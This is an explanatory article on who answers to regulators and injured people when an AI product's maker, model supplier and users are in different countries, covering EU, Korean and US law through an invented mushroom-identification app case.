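# Who is accountable when an AI product's maker, model supplier and users are in different countries

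## The parties, the countries and the legal questions

Cross-border accountability for AI products concerns who must answer to regulators, and who must compensate injured people, when a product's maker, model supplier and users are in different countries. Commonly, a company in one country builds an app that runs on a model trained by a company in a second country, and someone in a third country downloads it. Each country has its own rules on product safety, personal data and compensation. Since 2024 the EU has also had a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, which covers many companies outside the EU.

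When the parties are in different countries, people may have nobody to complain to. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a study of why checks on AI lag behind its use in the Global South, describes a child-welfare model that its users developed with an academic centre on another continent. If a model is documented in one country, trained in another and affects children in a third, each party can honestly say that another is responsible.

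### From model supplier to user

The model supplier develops a general-purpose model, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many different products. The maker develops the finished product and offers it under its own name, often through an app store. A deployer is a business or public body that uses the product in its work. The user is the individual who uses the product and may be harmed by it. A person who uses an app privately is a user, not a deployer. The AI Act uses the word "provider" for both the maker, as provider of an AI system, and the model supplier, as provider of a general-purpose AI model.

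The maker can use a supplier's model in two ways. The first is through an API, an interface over which one program sends requests to another. The model stays on the supplier's servers, which receive a photo and a question from the app and return an answer. The supplier can change the model or cut off the maker's access. The second is to download the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model and run them on computers of the maker's choosing. The supplier then has no part in running the product, may never learn that it exists, and cannot take back the copy.

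Documentation should travel with the model, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of roles in AI supply chains, notes that companies often disclose little about whom they depend on. Users pay the maker, usually through the store, and the maker pays the supplier if it charges for its API. Personal data also goes from the user to the maker and on to the supplier. A photo taken in a German wood, with its location, can reach a maker in Asia and a model supplier in America within seconds.

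"Chain" is a simplification, because one company can be both supplier and customer, and data from users can flow back to improve the model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats it as a network, and uses more than 13,000 public documents to map links among about 9,700 organisations. The search started from 36 large model developers and could not pick up private deals, so the map shows the most links around the best-known companies. It is much more likely to miss a small foreign app maker, which an injured user might need to trace.

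Even a complete map would not show who could have prevented a given harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each party knows. The model supplier knows its model's limits and usual failures, but not what others will do with it. The maker, often smaller and less expert, adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs. The deployer knows best how it will use the product, but may know nothing of faults that arose earlier in the supply chain. Commercial secrecy keeps the parties from sharing some of this knowledge. Some risks also appear only once the components work together, so no party had a warning to pass on.

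Reed and colleagues conclude from this that a regulator should divide duties among the parties. They would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible, and give the others duties in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. (Microsoft, which supplies both models and cloud services, funded the work.) *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) stresses that makers rely on a handful of upstream companies, whose influence over who can build and sell AI products is a reason to hold them responsible too.

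### Four questions that people often run together

Whether a foreign company is liable for an injury involves four separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

Which country's rules apply is decided differently for regulators and for courts hearing private compensation claims. A regulator generally applies only the law of its own legal order, and only within its regulatory reach, which is the set of people and conduct, including those abroad, that a country's rules claim to cover. A court hearing a compensation claim can apply another country's law. It follows rules for choosing between the laws of different countries, which often point to the place where the harm occurred, so a judge in Singapore may end up deciding a case under German law.

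One legal question is which court or regulator may hear the matter. A country's law may cover a company that its courts have no power to summon. Authority can also be split within one legal system. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI products while the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, so one faulty app may involve both.

One legal question is who must pay or act. It may be the maker, the supplier, the deployer or somebody else, and it may well be several of them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open-weight model from the United States. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's liability is relatively clear, but the American supplier's liability remains unsettled.

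The fourth question is whether anyone can enforce the result. An order or judgment has little effect on a company with no money, staff or property in the country that issued it, unless a foreign court or a business partner helps. An injured person can therefore win on the first three questions and still receive nothing.

Even a dispute between one person and one company can raise several of these questions at once. Tran recalls an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. It was uncertain which court could hear the claim, which law governed it and whether OpenAI was responsible for the chatbot's words, and the claim never went ahead.

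### Duties to regulators and liability to victims

A company owes a regulatory duty to the public, and an authority enforces it with orders and fines. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm, and the injured person enforces it. Regulation mostly works before harm occurs, and liability mostly works afterwards. Tran argues that research and lawmaking on AI have focused mostly on prevention and comparatively little on what happens to people who are harmed anyway.

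*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two kinds of EU law. The AI Act places duties on companies along the supply chain, while the Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products, including software. Strict liability does not require proof that the defendant was careless. Suppose a maker does everything the AI Act requires, including telling people that they are dealing with a machine and keeping its paperwork in order. A regulator then has no ground under the Act to fine it. But if the product was defective and injured someone, the maker still owes compensation, even if it was careful.

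A company that ignores a duty to appoint a representative in the EU also breaks the law, even if its product never hurts anybody, and any fine goes to the public purse. In the United States, California is suing OpenAI on behalf of the public, while a Florida man is suing it over his own injury, as CBS News reports in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. A victory for California would not compensate him. However, a breach of a mandatory safety rule can help a claimant prove that a product was defective.

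The distinction also limits the argument from knowledge and control. Ordering a company to prevent a risk it cannot see makes little sense. Making it pay is easier to defend, because a company can insure against losses it cannot predict in detail. Tran notes that insurance can compensate victims without anyone first working out which company in the chain was at fault, though this works less well across borders because courts, insurance markets and standards of compensation differ widely.

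Contracts between the companies do not change much for outsiders. A maker may promise to reimburse its model supplier for any claims, which determines which of them bears the loss, but the promise does not bind a regulator or an injured person who never signed it.

### The mushroom app

The rules are easier to compare on a single set of facts. The following case is invented.

A company in Singapore, with no office in the EU, makes a chatbot app that identifies mushrooms from photos. The app uses a US company's general-purpose model through an API. The maker has fine-tuned that model (trained it further for its own purpose), using 1% of the computing power that went into the original training. That percentage affects whether EU law also treats the maker as a model supplier. Apple's and Google's app stores offer the app in Germany. A German outdoor retailer uses it on guided walks, where customers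 photograph what they find. In January 2027 the app calls a poisonous mushroom edible, and a customer on one of the walks eats it and is injured. The app also stores customers' photos and locations.

Two variants change one fact each. In the own-brand variant, the retailer sells the app under its own brand. In the open-weight variant, the US company has published the model's weights, and the maker runs a downloaded copy.

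| Question | A German authority acts against the app | The injured customer claims compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rules apply? | Do EU and German rules reach a maker in Singapore? | Does the law of Germany, Singapore or a US state govern the claim? |
| Who may hear it? | Which national or EU authority is responsible? | Will a German court take a case against a company with no German office? |
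| Who must pay or act? | Must the maker, the supplier, the retailer or the stores correct or withdraw the app? | Which of them owes the customer money? |
| Can anyone enforce the result? | What can the authority do if Singapore sends no reply? | Where are the maker's assets, and will a court there honour a German judgment? |

A similar accident happened in July 2026, when a family of three in Guizhou, China, fell ill after an AI tool identified their wild mushrooms as not poisonous, as 张 and 胡 (2026) reported for Chinese state television in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*. Experts told the reporters that such tools measure how closely a photo resembles labelled pictures of a species and then look up whether that species is toxic. The tools don't test the mushroom itself for poison. A study of 12 identification tools found that the best failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine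 times in ten, according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* in the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times.

How the maker presents an answer may matter as much as the underlying model. The software company Quesma showed current models photos of 55 species and told them to reply with only Latin names. Across the models, 17% of the answers for the death cap named an edible species. For the funeral bell, also deadly, the figure was 23%, and the edible species named included velvet shank, which foragers pick in winter. In a second test, Quesma let nine models answer freely on 360 photos of poisonous mushrooms. They were no better at naming the species, but only one wrong answer came without a warning. A maker that cuts replies to a name and a verdict removes a safeguard that the supplier's model would have provided, which makes it harder to blame the supplier alone.

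The customer's share of responsibility is also open to argument. The French health agency, in ANSES's *Mushroom picking*, tells foragers not to rely on recognition apps. The mushroom expert for the German district of Ahrweiler gives the same advice in Rhein-Zeitung's *Experte warnt Sammler vor Apps* (2026), having already received 24 calls for help with suspected poisonings there that season. A defendant could cite such warnings. The customer could reply that people use an app because they lack the knowledge to identify mushrooms themselves, so few of them can catch its mistakes. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, laypeople from Germany identified 16.7% of native species on average, and 94% of them mistook the inedible bitter bolete for an edible mushroom.

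### Six answers and three disputed points

Lawmakers and scholars have offered six main answers to the question of who should be accountable. These answers can be combined, and EU law already combines several.

1. The law of the user's country should bind foreign companies that offer their products there, as the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) do for the EU.
2. Someone inside the user's country should answer for the foreign maker, for example an importer or a representative with a written mandate.
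3. The model supplier should answer, at least for faults that come from the model.
4. The business that deploys the product should answer, since it chose the product and put it in front of people.
5. App stores should keep unlawful AI products out, under their own rules and under laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act.
6. The company's home state should control what it sends abroad, or an international scheme should compensate the people it harms.

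How useful any of these is depends on three disputed points: whether regulators can enforce an order against a company that has nothing in their territory, whether an injured person can in practice sue across borders and collect the money, and how companies respond. Companies may comply, leave the market or rearrange their business so that a rule no longer applies to them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* cites a prediction that companies will exploit the AI Act's geographical limits to keep serving EU customers while avoiding its requirements.

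## Should the law of the user's country bind foreign companies?

A law with a wider reach gives companies less room to exploit its geographical limits. EU lawmakers gave the AI Act a wide reach on the principle that a company that profits from a market should follow that market's rules, wherever its offices are. The European Commission and the EU's data protection authorities defend this principle. When the US government attacked the EU's digital rules in September 2026, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to draft laws that protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

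The case for applying the law of the user's country is strongest from the user's side. Someone who downloads a chatbot in Leipzig cannot choose where its maker wrote the code or where the model runs, and usually cannot find out. She can vote for German and EU lawmakers, but not for those in Singapore or California. If her protection depended on a product's origin, two apps in the same store could come with quite different safeguards.

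Exempting foreign companies would also leave a company in Munich with costs that its foreign rivals avoid, and it could shed those costs by moving abroad. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its guidelines on the reach of the GDPR that the law is meant both to protect people in the EU fully and to put companies that compete there on equal terms. Physical goods have long been subject to the same approach. A toy from Shenzhen must meet EU safety rules before a shop in Lyon can sell it, and few people think this means the EU is legislating for China.

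The comparison with toys holds as long as the company supplies something in the EU. It is weaker when a law covers a product that never enters the EU, or how a company made the product in its home country, and the AI Act does both to some extent.

### The three triggers in the AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act lists everyone the Act applies to, including importers and representatives inside the EU. In most cases involving a foreign company, three of its conditions determine whether the Act applies.

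**Placing on the market.** The EU AI Act covers any company that first supplies an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it has an office there. It also covers a company that supplies a system directly to a deployer for first use in the EU. A Canadian company that sells CV-screening software to an employer in Lyon is covered, but one that sells only to employers in Canada is not, even if French citizens living in Montreal apply for the jobs. The Act does not cover research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions.

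Websites that anyone can open are harder to classify. EU market surveillance law, which also applies to AI systems, treats an online offer as made in the EU if the seller directs its business at a member state. A German-language listing with prices in euros suggests that the seller is doing so, but a Korean-language site probably doesn't qualify just because a few Germans happen to find it.

Under the EU AI Act, a Spanish bank that scores loan applicants with an American program has duties as a deployer, even if the program runs on a server in Ohio. The Act does not cover the bank's separate Mexican subsidiary when it scores Mexicans for Mexican branches. It also exempts personal, non-professional use, so a person in Madrid who plans a holiday with a chatbot has no deployer duties.

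The EU's AI Act also covers foreign companies that make or use AI systems "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, connects this rule to recital 22, an explanatory passage in the Act about EU businesses that contract work out to a company abroad, which does it with AI. Suppose a Dutch employer sends job applications to an agency in India, whose software ranks the candidates, and the agency emails the ranking back. The Act covers the agency and the software's maker, even though the software never enters the EU. It would cover neither if the agency were ranking candidates for a job in Mumbai. Without this rule, the Dutch employer could avoid much of the Act by sending its files abroad.

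*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) points out that the recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article requires only that it "is used" there. If a consultant in Nairobi uses an AI system to write a market analysis for a Kenyan client, and the client forwards it to an investor in Paris, the article's wording covers both the consultant and the system's maker, while the recital's covers neither. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles but not to override them, so the broad reading is possible. The narrow reading is more sensible, because nobody can plan for what other people later do with the output, but it could let a company avoid the Act just by writing "not intended for use in the EU" into its terms.

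A company covered by the Act does not necessarily have many duties. The heaviest ones apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives examples such as software that assesses whether somebody can get a certain job, loan or medical treatment. The Act also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. People alarmed by the Act's reach often overlook these limits. A foreign maker of a simple chatbot is covered, but its main duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

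### How the GDPR draws the line

The GDPR has applied since 2018. Article 3 sets out three situations in which it covers controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, who handle the data for them.

The GDPR applies to a company that has an establishment in the EU and processes personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, even if the servers are elsewhere. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a single employee or agent in the EU can be enough to count as an establishment if the arrangement is stable. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough.

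The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company with no establishment in the EU if it offers goods or services, free or paid, to people there. The company must intend to serve them, and its choice of language or currency, or a mention of European customers, can be evidence of that. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines give the example of an American start-up whose city-map app for tourists includes Paris and Rome, which the GDPR covers. The GDPR does not cover an American news app aimed only at the US market, even when an American tourist opens it on holiday in Europe.

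The remaining trigger is monitoring behaviour that takes place in the EU. European authorities have applied it to Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search tool from photos on the web, including photos of people in Europe. It doesn't cover a retailer that tracks shoppers only in its New York stores, even if some of them are French, because it depends on where people are and not on their nationality.

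Intention matters more under the GDPR than under the AI Act's output trigger. The GDPR applies to a company without an EU establishment only if the company directs some conduct at people in the EU or observes them, so it is better at excluding companies whose contact with the EU is accidental. But it only covers personal data. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in reply to an anonymous question, the GDPR may not apply, even if many Europeans read the answer.

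### Training that took place abroad

The AI Act's copyright rule reaches furthest beyond the EU. Article 53 requires a model supplier to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy works for data mining, even commercially, unless the owner has opted out, and the policy must include a way to find and respect those opt-outs.

Suppose a US supplier copies articles from a French newspaper onto servers in Virginia and trains a model on them, although the newspaper has opted out. Copyright is territorial, meaning that each country's law governs copying within that country, so French copyright law does not cover the copying in Virginia. Because of the same rule, Getty Images dropped its claim in London over the training of Stability AI's image model, as it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The EU's AI Act, however, requires a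 supplier that wants to offer a model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and recital 106 extends this to training anywhere in the world. According to William Fry, the aim is to keep suppliers from gaining an advantage from less onerous rules abroad.

Copyright scholars dispute whether this works. The part about training abroad appears in the recital and not in the article, which requires a policy to comply with "Union law". If EU copyright law does not govern copying in Virginia, a policy to comply with it may not restrict that copying. Critics also object to the result. Japan's copyright law broadly permits copying for data analysis, so a Japanese supplier could act lawfully at every step and still break an EU rule. Since suppliers normally train one model for the whole world, a French opt-out would also change the model that users in Osaka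 get.

Defenders reply that the rule is a condition for entering the market. It only lets a regulator insist on the policy, and does not make the copying in Virginia an infringement or give the French newspaper a claim for damages over it. Countries do set such conditions on how foreigners make things. The United States, for example, bars imports made with forced labour, wherever the work took place. That precedent counters the complaint that a country may never consider how things are made abroad. It is weaker support for a rule on AI training, because nearly every country condemns forced labour but countries disagree sharply about training. The textual objection is stronger, and lawmakers could remove it by moving the recital's sentence into the article.

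### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online intermediaries that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It adds duties for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot included. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million EU users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

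OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT creates for society, including illegal content, harm to minors, and effects on mental health and elections. It has four months from notification, "by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. One press account, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026), instead puts the deadline at the end of November. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that many of the questions the decision raises will be answered only as the Commission supervises the service over the coming months.

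A threshold of this kind avoids the problem of the forwarded email, because no company acquires 45 million users in a place by accident. A company with that many users can also afford lawyers. But the threshold exempts small apps, which can also cause poisonings.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Other countries have made similar choices. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, regulates high-impact AI (the counterpart of the EU's high-risk systems), sets safety duties for the most powerful systems, and requires transparency for generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

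Article 4 applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. In the column *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, the lawyer 이 (2026) writes that the Act covers a foreign company with no server or office in Korea if it offers a service in Korean or earns money from Korean users. The Act would not cover a medical program that only Canadian hospitals use, on Canadian patients. On its face, Article 4 is broader than either EU law, since an effect is enough without an offer.

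The Act also requires some foreign companies without a Korean address or office to appoint a domestic representative. Meeting one of these conditions is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, or about $662 million at the rate that the US International Trade Administration uses;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year;
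- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year;
- an earlier fine for disobeying an order from the science ministry to stop or correct a violation.

The representative submits safety results for the most powerful systems, asks the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, and helps the company keep its safety documents accurate. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the law treats the breach as the company's own.

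South Korea's AI Act binds small foreign makers as well as large ones, because Article 4, which applies the Act abroad, sets no minimum size. The Act's size thresholds limit only the duty to appoint a representative, so the ministry may have nobody in Korea to contact about a small maker's compliance. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, objects that the thresholds spare all but the largest foreign companies and describes this as a high bar for applying the Act abroad, but the thresholds don't determine whether the Act applies.

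Even the large companies have been slow to report a representative. By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the Act took effect, only Anthropic had done so, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026), and the government planned to meet the others before the end of the year. Part of the reason may be that the fine is a flat 20 million won (roughly $13,000), however often a company offends, and that the ministry announced in September 2025 that it would defer fines for at least a year, as The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported. Korea's competition authority is now being stricter under a separate consumer law. It has told large foreign platforms, including OpenAI, to appoint representatives by 21 January 2027 or face investigation, according to Lee's *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative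 rule* (2026).

### Overreach and conflicting duties

One objection is that if every country applied its law to foreign companies as the EU and Korea do, an app maker with four employees would need to know the law of nearly 200 countries. The usual reply is that the maker can choose its markets. Apple's and Google's stores let developers select the countries in which an app appears, so a maker that cannot follow German rules need not offer its app in Germany. This works for apps in stores but doesn't help a company whose output somebody else takes into another country, which is a good reason to read the AI Act's output trigger narrowly.

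Another objection is that people outside the EU, in Kenya or Brazil for example, could end up living with rules they never voted on. Companies often find one global version cheaper than several, and William Fry expects that the AI Act could become a worldwide standard in practice. But companies choose to use a single version, and for many duties they could do otherwise. An app can show a notice in Germany and leave it out elsewhere. The objection has more force for training data, where separate versions would be very expensive.

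Governments can also invoke this principle to apply laws that its European defenders dislike. China requires generative AI services offered to its public, including those from abroad, to uphold "core socialist values". Anyone who thinks that serving a market is reason enough to follow its rules has to accept that China may insist on this inside China. Defenders can accept this without approving of the rule, since a company that finds it intolerable can stay out of the market. But if they are consistent, they cannot accept a government controlling what the company shows to people elsewhere.

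Two countries' laws sometimes conflict. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence, including ones that users had deleted. But the GDPR gives people in the EU a right to have their data erased. OpenAI was subject to both for some months, before its general duty to keep new conversations ended that September. True conflicts, where one law demands what another forbids, are much rarer than cases where one law is merely stricter. In those cases a company can satisfy both laws by following the stricter one, and complaints about "conflicting" rules are often about the cost of doing so.

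### The US government's opposition

The most powerful opponent is the US government, which has mostly attacked the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest platforms, rather than the AI Act. In a February 2025 memorandum that named both laws, President Trump told agencies to scrutinise foreign rules that he said discriminated against US technology, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*.

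The dispute escalated in July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, responded in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that the EU "continues to target the most competitive U.S. companies". A day later Trump announced a formal investigation of the EU's trade practices, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act can lead to tariffs, but the announcement did not open one, and the formal steps were still pending on 27 July, according to TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026). In November, USTR (2026) issued Section 301 findings against 14 economies, including the EU, but these concern excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules.

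In December 2025, the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the DSA. X and Musk asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court. In September 2026, the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announced that the United States had applied to support them.

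The department accuses the Commission of trying to reach "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That complaint is hard to defend for a service that Europeans use every day. The department also objects that the Commission counted Musk personally, and separate American companies that he owns, as providers of the service. This complaint is more serious, because companies in the same group are separate in law, and a court might well find that the Commission went too far up the chain of owners. But such a ruling would not undermine the principle that the law of the user's country should bind foreign companies, because the Commission could still regulate whichever company runs X for people in the EU.

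American law also makes it awkward for Washington to object to the EU's reach. In 1945 a US appeals court ruled against the aluminium producer Alcoa, holding that US competition law covered agreements made abroad if the parties meant to affect American imports and did affect them. The AI Act's recital sets a similar test for output. The Commission insists that its rules apply equally to all companies operating in the EU, but the burden of its laws for the very largest platforms falls largely on American companies. This criticism applies less to the AI Act, because most of its duties depend on what a system does, not on how many people use it. However, ChatGPT's designation brings a leading American AI product under one of the two laws that Washington most dislikes.

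### The mushroom app

For the main version of the example, these rules give fairly clear results.

| Party | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Maker in Singapore | Inside: it supplies the app in Germany through the stores | Inside: it offers a service to people in Germany |
| US model supplier, API | Inside as a model supplier, unless it clearly excluded the EU | Probably inside: it processes the photos for a service aimed at Germany |
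| US model supplier, open weights | Same as for the API | Outside as regards the photos, which it never receives |
| German retailer | Inside: a deployer in the EU | Inside for any customer data that it handles |
| Injured customer | No duties: personal use | No duties: personal use |

The entries for the model supplier follow Commission guidelines, which generally treat a model as placed on the EU market when it reaches the EU inside another company's product. In the variant where the retailer sells the product under its own brand, the retailer takes on the maker's role under the AI Act. This removes much of the cross-border problem because the retailer is in Germany.

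The maker's position would be uncertain if it had never offered the app in Europe and a tourist from Singapore used it in a German wood. The maker would not have placed the app on the EU market, but the app's answer is output, and the tourist would have used it in Germany. The AI Act would therefore cover the maker on the article's literal wording, but not on the recital's. The GDPR would probably not apply, for the same reason as with the American news app, unless the maker's record of the tourist's locations amounted to monitoring.

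In the example, both EU laws apply to the maker, but under the AI Act it has to do little more than tell users they are dealing with a machine. Identifying mushrooms is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act doesn't require the maker to have a risk-management system or test the app's accuracy before releasing it. The GDPR adds duties about photos and locations, but these don't concern whether the app correctly identifies a poisonous mushroom.

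## Should someone inside the user's country answer for a foreign maker?

In the EU, the duty to make the app safe comes from product law. Under that law, when a product comes from outside the EU, such as from a maker in Singapore, a company inside the EU should also answer for it. This gives injured people someone nearby to sue and regulators someone nearby to contact.

EU law has applied this idea to ordinary products since 1985, making the importer of a defective product liable as if it had made the product itself. If a toaster from Shenzhen burns down a kitchen in Hanover, the owner can sue the importer in Hamburg, and the importer can try to recover the money from the factory. Although the importer did not build the toaster, it chose the factory and earned money on the sale, and it could have tested the toaster and put a reimbursement clause in its contract. The job of pursuing a claim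 in China then falls to a trading company with lawyers instead of the toaster's owner.

A new directive adds companies to the list. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a bill to put the directive into national law, explains that more products now come from makers outside the EU and that injured people can find it hard to enforce claims against those makers.

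### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. According to its recitals, this includes AI systems, and a provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer. Under the 1985 directive, lawyers argued for decades about whether software supplied without a disc or a device was a product.

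Information does not count as a product, and this exception could matter a great deal for chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that an Austrian newspaper was not strictly liable for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American court likewise refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia strictly liable after two people relied on the book and needed liver transplants.

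A maker can argue that a chatbot's answer is information too, but the argument against this seems better. A book gives every reader the same words, while an app processes one person's photo and produces an assessment of it. The European Union's recitals also describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and the American judges suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what its designers intended. But the new directive has no case law yet, and a court could accept the maker's argument.

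The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. A purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough for a claim.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presents the product, how people can be expected to use and misuse it, and whether it can learn after release. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Courts also consider warnings, but a maker cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. A product does not become defective just because a better version comes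 out.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's free code into a paid app, the company is liable for defects in the code and the volunteer is not. Software also counts as commercial if people provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

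### Evidence and defences

Even under strict liability, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The test results and logs she needs to prove this are usually on the maker's computers.

Under the European Union's directive, once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and take trade secrets into account. It presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

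These rules are less useful against a company that stands in for the maker. A defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, and an importer or representative may have safety documents but none of the app's logs. The claimant would then probably have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. In its bill, the German government estimates that disclosure will cost companies in Germany about €26,000 a year in total, which suggests that it expects very few disclosure orders.

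A maker can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It can also show that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This second defence fails if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control, so it will rarely help the maker of an app.

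A maker is not liable for a product it never placed on the market. Since the directive defines the market as the EU market, a company in Singapore might argue that it sold its product only in Asia and that an importer brought it to Europe. According to its explanatory notes, the German bill uses a different word for putting a product into circulation to prevent that argument.

### Who is liable under Article 8

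Article 8 of the directive lists the parties in this order:

1. The manufacturer of the product. This includes a company that puts its own name or trademark on a product that somebody else made.
2. The manufacturer of a defective component, which might include a model inside an app.
3. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative.
4. If there is no importer in the EU and no representative, the fulfilment service provider, a company that carries out at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product.
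5. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it. The law treats it as the manufacturer.
6. A distributor, if nobody can identify a liable company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or to name the distributor that supplied it, within a month of the injured person's request.
7. An online platform on which consumers buy from traders, under the same one-month rule, but only if an average consumer would believe that the platform itself, or a trader under its control, supplies the product.

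Under the European Union's text, a representative is liable alongside both the importer and the maker. The text lists the importer and the representative without ranking them, and only the fulfilment service provider's liability depends on other parties being missing. The German bill joins the importer and the representative with "and". Law firms' summaries differ on this point, and some say a representative is liable only when there is no importer.

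An injured person can claim the whole amount from any one of the liable companies. If she has lost €40,000, she can collect all of it from a representative in Dublin, which must then try to recover the money from the maker. Neither the terms the user accepted nor national law can limit what the representative owes her.

A shop that names only the foreign maker does not satisfy the rule for distributors, because the maker is neither a liable company in the EU nor a distributor that supplied the shop. A shop that buys directly from a maker with no importer or representative in the EU can therefore end up liable for the full amount.

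### National laws in Germany and Austria

The directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that Germany's parliament passed its act in October and that the new rules apply from the December deadline. The act replaces one from 1989. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the German states, had raised concerns about the burden on makers and on businesses that become liable for the first time.

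Austria is late. It consulted on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had still not introduced a bill in parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article for small businesses by a software developer.

The delay particularly affects cross-border cases. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so until Austria passes its law, an injured person in Vienna cannot use Article 8 against a foreign maker's representative. Austria's existing act covers importers but not representatives. Austrian courts must interpret that act in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, and the injured person might be able to sue the state for missing the deadline, but both options are more complicated than suing a company that the law explicitly makes liable.

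### Representatives who deal with regulators

Other EU laws require foreign companies to have someone in the EU, mainly so that authorities have a contact there. Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has barred consumer products from the market unless a "responsible person" in the EU looks after their safety paperwork. That can be the maker, if it is in the EU, or an importer, an authorised representative or a fulfilment service provider. The AI Act and the GDPR have their own rules on representatives.

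| Stand-in | Who needs one | What it must do | What it may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible person, General Product Safety Regulation | Makers of consumer products | Check and hand over safety documents, report dangers, help to remove them | Fines under national law for its own failures |
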